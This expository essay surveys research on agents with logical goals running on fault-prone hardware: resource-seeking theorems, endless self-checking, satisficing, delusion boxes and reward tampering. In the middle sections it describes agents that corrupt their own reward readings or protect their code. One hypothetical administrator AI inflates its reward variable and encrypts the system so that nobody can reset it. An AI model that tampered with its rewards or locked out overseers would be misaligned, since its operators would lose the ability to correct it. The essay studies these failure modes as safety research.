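A question in pure mathematics can give an agent a reason to build things and look at them. In the discussion of *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, Nesov points out that sensing can resolve logical uncertainty even when an agent has no uncertainty about how the world is defined. An agent that has forgotten a theorem it once proved can read it from a separate store. Similarly, an agent can build a supercomputer and read the display because that is easier than working out what the display must show.

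### A model of an agent that takes resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument about resources into theorems. Its model divides a universe into regions, each in some state. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up or produce resources, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total value.

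An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value. Suppose the Riemann machine is indifferent to a forest, and that three conditions hold:

1. Some plan for the forest yields new resources and gives back whatever it used.
2. These new resources are enough to carry out a certain plan elsewhere, and the two plans don't compete for the same resources.
3. The plan elsewhere leads to a better result than the machine could achieve there without outside resources.

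Then every optimal plan takes resources from the forest. A plan that takes nothing from the forest can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without outside resources, and by the third condition the machine can do better than that. The forest contributes the same value either way, so nothing offsets the gain. If the machine cares a little about the forest, the conclusion still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the forest's state could matter.

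A toy universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, and it ignores one region. If the regions it cares about start with at least as many 0s as the ignored region has cells, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the usable cells in the ignored region.

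Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI can take humanity's resources as well as the abundant resources elsewhere. They are replying to people who expect such AIs to leave humanity alone because so much is available elsewhere. Anyone who expects an AI to spare a forest, for example, has to argue that stripping it would use up more resources than it yields.

This reply is weaker against the Riemann machine. Suppose its goal is worth 1 if it ends up with a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it already has everything it needs to find one. Extra resources then can't improve the result, so the third condition fails. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the machine will fell the forest, though it doesn't rule it out. The pi machine meets the condition for as long as more resources let it compute more digits.

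The model also leaves out the need for computing power, which is the point of Minsky's example. Its agent finds the best plan without effort, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare to being more or less omniscient. Such an agent would not need a supercomputer to search for a proof, because it could just write the proof down. They suggest that agents with limited reasoning may have additional reasons to seek computing power and hard-to-compute logical truths, but they leave this for later work. Their agent is also separate from its universe, so it has no hardware of its own that could fail. The model can imitate the agent's death or slow thinking by restricting its actions, but they admit that this is ad hoc.

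### Checking a finished proof

On fallible hardware, the Riemann machine may always have a use for more resources. Even after it has found a proof and stored the answer, some chance of error remains, because a fault may have spoiled a step in the proof or changed the stored answer. A machine that maximises the probability of being right will use anything that reduces that chance, such as another check, a second processor of a different design or a better-shielded vault. It has no reason to spare the forest if its goal gives no value to anything except being right.

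Suppose there is a 1% chance that the finished proof contains an error. Each check has a 90% chance of finding an existing error, independently of the other checks, and never raises a false alarm. The machine can repair any error it finds. Each check then reduces the probability of a remaining error to about a tenth of what it was.

| Checks already done | Remaining doubt | Gain from one more check |
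|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.000000009 |
| 7 | 1 in a billion | 0.0000000009 |

The gain never reaches zero, so a machine that can check for free never stops. Now suppose that each check has a fixed cost c, measured on the same scale as the goal, where a correct answer is worth 1. After n checks, the machine does another one only if

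0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ > c.

If c is one billionth, the seventh check is worth doing and the eighth isn't. Dividing c by a thousand makes only three more checks worthwhile. The remaining doubt also limits the value of any larger project. Once that doubt is down to one in a billion, even a planet-sized supercomputer can't add more than a billionth to the machine's expected score. The argument for endless checking therefore depends on c being exactly zero, or on c shrinking as fast as the gain from each check.

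Not every further check helps, because a check has value only if it could change the stored answer. Suppose the machine started out undecided and gets its answer from a yes-or-no calculation that errs 1% of the time. A second run that agrees makes the machine surer, but one that disagrees takes it back to 50%. On average it is still 99% likely to be right, so the second run has gained it nothing. It gains only if it is willing to do a third run to break a tie, as in the vote among three machines. After several runs that agree, one more can't overturn the answer, but a long enough series could, so the machine always gains from some further series of checks. If a common-cause fault limits what the series can achieve, the machine has a reason to build a different kind of checker.

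Designers can add a penalty to the goal, but they have to choose carefully what it covers. If it penalizes only the number of checks, the machine may turn the forest into a computer that runs a few extremely thorough checks.

Without such a penalty, the reason to stop checking has to come from the goal itself. The pi machine has one, because checking old digits takes time away from computing new ones. The Riemann machine may have one too, because checking may be risky. If every check has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting a correct answer, the machine should stop after about seven checks, as in the example. But it could reduce this risk by making backups and building better memory, and the forest would be useful for both.

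### Ways to make the machine stop

A designer could limit the effort, for instance to a thousand hours of computing. If a counter switches the machine off after that, the machine will stop, provided the counter works, but by then it may have built a second machine that has no counter. If the limit is instead part of the goal, so that the machine's goal is to be right *and* to have used at most a thousand hours, it also has to be unsure whether it has stayed within the limit. Clocks can fail, so it would gain from checking the clock. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider research on limited agents promising, but say that it isn't yet clear how to design an AI that reliably avoids seeking resources.

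Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that agents could "satisfice", or accept any plan that passes a certain threshold. If the Riemann machine only has to reduce its doubt to one in a million, it can stop after four checks. It then has no reason to continue, but the threshold doesn't rule out excess, since a plan that covers the Earth in supercomputers passes too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful agent to do the job is a surefire way to satisfice. The threshold also has to apply to the machine's actual estimate of its doubt. A machine that maximises the probability that its doubt is *really* below one in a million will go on checking.

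A more drastic remedy is to define the goal as running one program once, such as a proof search of a quadrillion steps. If the goal refers to the program as a mathematical object, the output is already fixed and the agent has nothing to do. If it refers to a physical run, the agent may be unsure whether the run followed the program. The goal allows only one run, so the agent can't check by repeating it. But it can spend a century building the most reliable computer it can before starting, or examine the traces of the run afterwards.

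Nesov raised a similar worry about Slepnev's suggestion of an AI that outputs a single action and then stops. Slepnev thought such an AI would be safe if it knew physics perfectly and used a proof checker. Nesov answered that it might still fill the future with problem-solving machinery that never decides anything. A single action is enough to start building such machinery.

A pocket calculator runs its program once and stops. It doesn't compare plans by how likely they are to produce a correct answer, so the argument for endless checking doesn't apply to it. Its user has to decide whether the answer needs another check.

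## When the machinery that evaluates a logical goal fails

Suppose an agent's goal is a mathematical function U that gives each plan a score between 0 and 1, which the agent uses to compare plans. Each plan's score is a logical fact, but to learn it the agent has to run a physical process, which may go wrong. The process stores its result in a memory cell, which the agent reads when it chooses a plan.

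Even if the process ran correctly, the cell may later change. In the usual 64-bit format for numbers, flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. The agent would then read that huge score for the plan, although the value of U for the plan is still 0.5.

### How a search selects errors

A simple agent could choose its plan with this loop:

```
best_score = minus infinity
for each plan:
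    s = score(plan)
    if s > best_score:
        best_plan = plan
        best_score = s
carry out best_plan
```

Suppose the agent scores 1,000 plans whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a fault makes it read the score of one random plan as 5. It scores the other 999 correctly, but it always picks the misread plan because 5 is the highest score. That plan is almost certainly not the best one. Its true score is 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.999 for the best plan.

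If the fault had made the agent read the score as −5, the loop would have rejected the plan. That does harm only if the plan was the best of the 1,000, in which case the agent takes the runner-up, which is about 0.001 worse. The downward error therefore lowers the chosen plan's true score by about a millionth of a point on average, compared with about half a point for the upward error.

A longer search can make the problem worse. The table is based on an assumed one-in-a-million chance that a fault raises any given score above 1.

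| Plans scored | Chance of at least one inflated score | Average true score of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9985 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.68 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.50 |

Going from 1,000 plans to 10 million would improve the result by about 0.001 on perfect hardware, but on this machine it makes the agent pick a plan at random.

The agent can protect itself with little extra computation by scoring the winning plan again before acting on it. If a stray particle inflated the first score, the second will almost certainly be correct, and the agent can move on to the next plan. But a permanent defect like core 59's would cause the same error again, so the agent should get the second score from a machine of a different design. It can also reject any score above 1, since U never exceeds 1, but that won't catch a poor plan wrongly scored at 0.9999.

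### Plans that cause their own false scores

Participants in an online discussion considered a worse case, in which the plan causes the error. An AI scores descriptions of possible futures, and one description happens to disturb the hardware processing it, which produces an enormous score. Nobody has changed the code, and the machine returns the same score whenever it processes that description. A more powerful search is more likely to find such a description, because it looks for whatever scores highest.

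One participant objected that the AI would not want this to happen. If the AI compares a future in which its scoring works with one in which its scoring fails, even the vulnerable machine scores both correctly, because neither description triggers the fault. The AI would then prefer the future in which its scoring works, so it has a reason to fix the problem in advance, for example by adding redundant hardware or comparing several differently built versions of its software.

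The person who had raised the worry agreed, but said this depends on what the AI considers first. If it finds the dangerous description before it considers the reliability of its hardware, it already has a plan with an unbeatable score. Judged by that score, a repair that made it give up the plan would be a terrible idea. The objector thought such errors would rarely arise by accident, since most faults crash a program or break something unimportant. The reply was that a powerful search for high scores might find such errors even if they rarely arise by accident.

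An agent with goal U has a reason to want correct scores, as the objector said, but the loop above never checks whether they are correct, so this reason can't affect which plan it chooses. A designer would have to add that check, for example by having every winning plan verified independently. Whether any description can cause a particular machine to score it incorrectly is an empirical question.

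### Whether the agent would welcome a false reading

Suppose the agent can write a 1 directly into the memory cell. If it values the function U, this achieves nothing, because U doesn't rate a plan higher for having a false score. The agent may even do worse, since it needs correct readings for its later choices, so it seems that it would protect its hardware. If the agent instead values the number in the cell, writing the 1 is a perfect plan, and it seems that the agent would corrupt its hardware.

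An agent whose goal is the output of a constant program, such as Nesov's world(), has no reason to do either.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines a similar temptation. Its agents, modelled on AIXI, receive all their observations through a "delusion box", which they can program to replace those observations with anything. The paper considers four such agents, which differ in what they try to maximise.

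| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that is part of its observations | Shows itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Makes its observations predictable |
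| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out, weighted by their probability | Avoids using it constantly |

Using the box is clearly worthwhile for the reinforcement-learning agent only when it is fairly sure that the box exists. If the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two thirds if r is 0.5, and about 91% if r is 0.9. The goal-seeking agent may need a much lower probability, because it prefers to reach its goal early. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal honestly, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough.

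The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because the box can show only what the agent programmed it to show. To learn about the world outside, the agent has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is for a version that already knows its environment.

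The delusion box supports the claim that an agent that values a reading will corrupt it. A Riemann machine that maximised how often it saw "proof found" on its screen would have a reason to program the box to show those words. The delusion box doesn't test the other claim, that an agent that values the function will protect its hardware, because all four agents get their scores from their observations.

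Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can avoid self-delusion by defining the agent's utility in terms of its model of the world. Such an agent wouldn't gain from fake observations if its model showed that nothing outside had improved. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but notes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair. However, the model is also stored in memory, and a fault there could make it record an improvement that never happened.

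### Agents that protect a false reading

An agent that values the reading may also protect its hardware. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compare the other agents with a "survival agent", which scores 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The box already gives the reinforcement-learning agent the highest possible reward, so it only has to keep running the code that controls the box.

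*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a technical report by Everitt and Hutter (2018), describes a hypothetical automated system administrator that notices that one variable in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It sets the variable far above the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the value again. Someone who saw only the encryption might think the program was protecting its ability to do its job.

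Everitt and Hutter analyse what it takes for an agent to protect the right thing. An agent that maximises its reward signal tries to make this sum as large as possible:

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward the agent receives at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a corrupted machine reports the highest reward at every step, the sum is as large as it can be. Everitt and Hutter's alternative, which they call simulation optimisation, replaces the future rewards with the agent's present judgement of the future:

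γR(h₁) + γ²R(h₂) + γ³R(h₃) + …

Here R is the agent's current reward function, and each h is the predicted history of the agent's actions and observations up to that step. The agent predicts what would happen if it tampered with its reward function, then judges those events by R. Installing a function that always returns 1 therefore doesn't make the predicted events any better according to R.

The agent can still tamper with its observations, because R depends on them. A surveillance system rewarded for recording little crime could black out its cameras.

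An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function will protect that function only if it also expects to act differently if the function changes. Suppose a machine has 100 days to work, and each useful day is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a fault will replace its reward function before the first day, which would make all its later work worthless. The machine can prevent this by spending one day building a shield. An agent that takes the fault into account expects 99 with the shield and 90 without it, so it builds the shield. An agent that assumes it will follow its present plan whatever happens expects 99 with the shield and 100 without it, so it doesn't build one.

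Everitt and Hutter call these agents self-corruption aware and self-corruption unaware. They note that awareness does not help if the agent maximises the reward signal. Such an agent would try to keep maximising the signal, but it would accept any reward function that made the signal high.

So the simple argument about protecting the function needs two additions. The agent has to judge the future by its present function, and it has to foresee how damage would change its behaviour. Even then, its hardware has to calculate R correctly now. If a fault inflates the present calculation for one plan, an agent that satisfies both conditions may choose that plan, just as the loop would. (Everitt and Hutter replaced the report in 2019 with a paper on reward tampering.)

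### When the world can rewrite the agent's memory

An agent could look for faults by checking its records of earlier scores and decisions, but the environment can change these too. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring prove that an agent with infinite computing power could sometimes detect such changes. If its memory contains an action that its decision rule would not have chosen, the memory is false.

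They also prove that an environment can get around this test any number of times. It lets the agent's memory grow for a while, deletes the last half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation, and lets the agent continue from there. The agent would have chosen every action in the shortened record, so the record looks genuine. The number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to elapsed time.

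An agent can do better by acting at random. Suppose an environment offers two actions, A and B, and keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records which action the agent takes on the second step, and afterwards rewards the agent only when it takes the other one. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets one about half the time.

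In this model, the environment can change what the agent remembers but can't make it misapply its decision rule. The consistency test depends on the agent applying the rule correctly. On a real machine, a mismatch between a recorded action and a recalculated one could mean that the memory is false or that the recalculation went wrong.

### Agents that the world computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring remove this remaining protection in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines what it becomes. An outside device still runs the code, perfectly and instantly. In the second stage, the environment carries out the agent's computations instead.

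The value of an agent with a given past is then

V(past) = Σ ρ(next | past) × [γ u(past, next) + V(past, next)].

"Next" stands for the contents of the agent's part of the world at the next step, and ρ is the probability that the world produces those contents. The utility function u scores the history so far, γ is the weight for that step, and the sum covers every possibility. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length. Designers only have to limit the length of the starting program, because the world determines how much the agent can compute after that.

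Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart. The best starting program keeps the heart intact for longest on average, and may need to learn about gliders and avoid them to do so.

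The equation can reward protection against hardware faults in the same way, without a separate goal of maintaining the hardware. Suppose one program earns 1 at each step but has a 10% chance of being destroyed after every step. Another spends a fifth of its effort on repairs, so it earns only 0.8 per step, but its chance of being destroyed is 1%. If we ignore the weights γ, the first program earns 10 on average before it is destroyed, and the second earns 80.

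The paper mainly offers a definition and proves little about how such agents would behave. It does observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is a possible world that never rewards it and always rewards everyone else.

The framework treats a fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, as an ordinary event with a probability under ρ. The equation therefore accounts for faults only if ρ does, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ for our own universe. The equation also applies u without error, because it ranks starting programs from outside the world. A program inside the world has to calculate any scores it needs on hardware that may fail. Programs that handle this well would rank higher, but the ranking doesn't show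 how they do it.

Orseau and Ring say that their definition also avoids the problem of an agent reasoning about itself, because it selects the best program whether or not that program reasons about itself. But a program that plans its own future still faces the problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises follow-up work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In a model based on formal logic, they found that a naive agent of this kind may reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

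### Which computations the world runs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) deal with logical facts more directly. They object that an agent like AIXI describes the world in terms of its own observations. For such an agent, "everything changes once the camera goes black" is a simple hypothesis, so covering its camera with a towel makes it very unsure about the world. A physicist would still expect the laws of nature to hold.

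In their theory, a hypothesis jointly describes the state of the physical world and the "computational universe", a complete list of what every program in some finite set outputs. A single hypothesis can therefore connect logical facts with empirical ones, for instance by stating that a lamp is on if a certain program outputs 1. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent may use a set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian uses one, and that it judges each policy by the worst expected result across the set.

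The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines, from such a hypothesis, which computations the world runs. Roughly, the world has run a program if changing the program's output in the hypothesis would contradict something the physical world records. The agent's losses depend on what programs output and which of them the world runs. A "selfish" agent, for example, may care about runs of its own code.

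Kosoy and Appel prove an exact result for a single program that outputs 0 or 1, when the agent has no idea which it outputs. Let d be the largest difference that the program's output makes to the probability of any physical event. Then the probability that the world has not run the program is at most 1 − d.

This can be applied to a faulty display. Suppose nothing else in the world depends on the program's output. (The table is an original illustration.)

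| Display | d | Greatest probability that the world hasn't run the program |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0% |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 0.98 | 2% |
| Wrong 50% of the time | 0 | 100% |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0% |
| Stuck on "1" | 0 | 100% |

The limit in the second row is 2% because a display that is wrong 1% of the time behaves like one that shows the right answer 98% of the time and the result of a coin toss the other 2%, which is right half the time by luck. A display that is always wrong still counts as showing that the world has run the program, because anyone could recover the output by reversing its answer.

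An agent that valued the running of this program would therefore gain nothing from jamming the display on "1", even if it preferred the answer "1". It also wouldn't mind a display that was always wrong, though a person reading it would. In a real machine, the circuits behind a jammed display might still carry the correct result, so the program might still have run.

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a computation but can never rule it out, because a more detailed description of the physical world may reveal a computation that a coarser one missed. The theory also requires that running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy acknowledges in the discussion of the post that this makes the destruction of the universe always the worst outcome, though people can easily imagine worse ones. About a year later, she called this the strongest objection to the theory and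 said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

The theory doesn't cover how an agent should respond to possible hardware faults. The agent can run programs on a computer, and a rule specifies which sequences of observations are consistent with which computational universes. In Kosoy and Appel's example rule, if the agent runs a program and sees the output 1, the program must really output 1. Under their definition for evaluating a policy, which they call tentative, the agent is responsible only for choices it makes when its memories are real and its computer is working correctly.

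Under that rule, an agent that sees "prime" on its display chooses its next action by considering only the computational universes in which the number is prime. Its policy's rating under the theory doesn't depend on what the agent would do if the number were composite and the display were wrong. Kosoy and Appel leave the details of the rule open, so a version of it could allow for wrong outputs, but that version would need an error rate for the computer.
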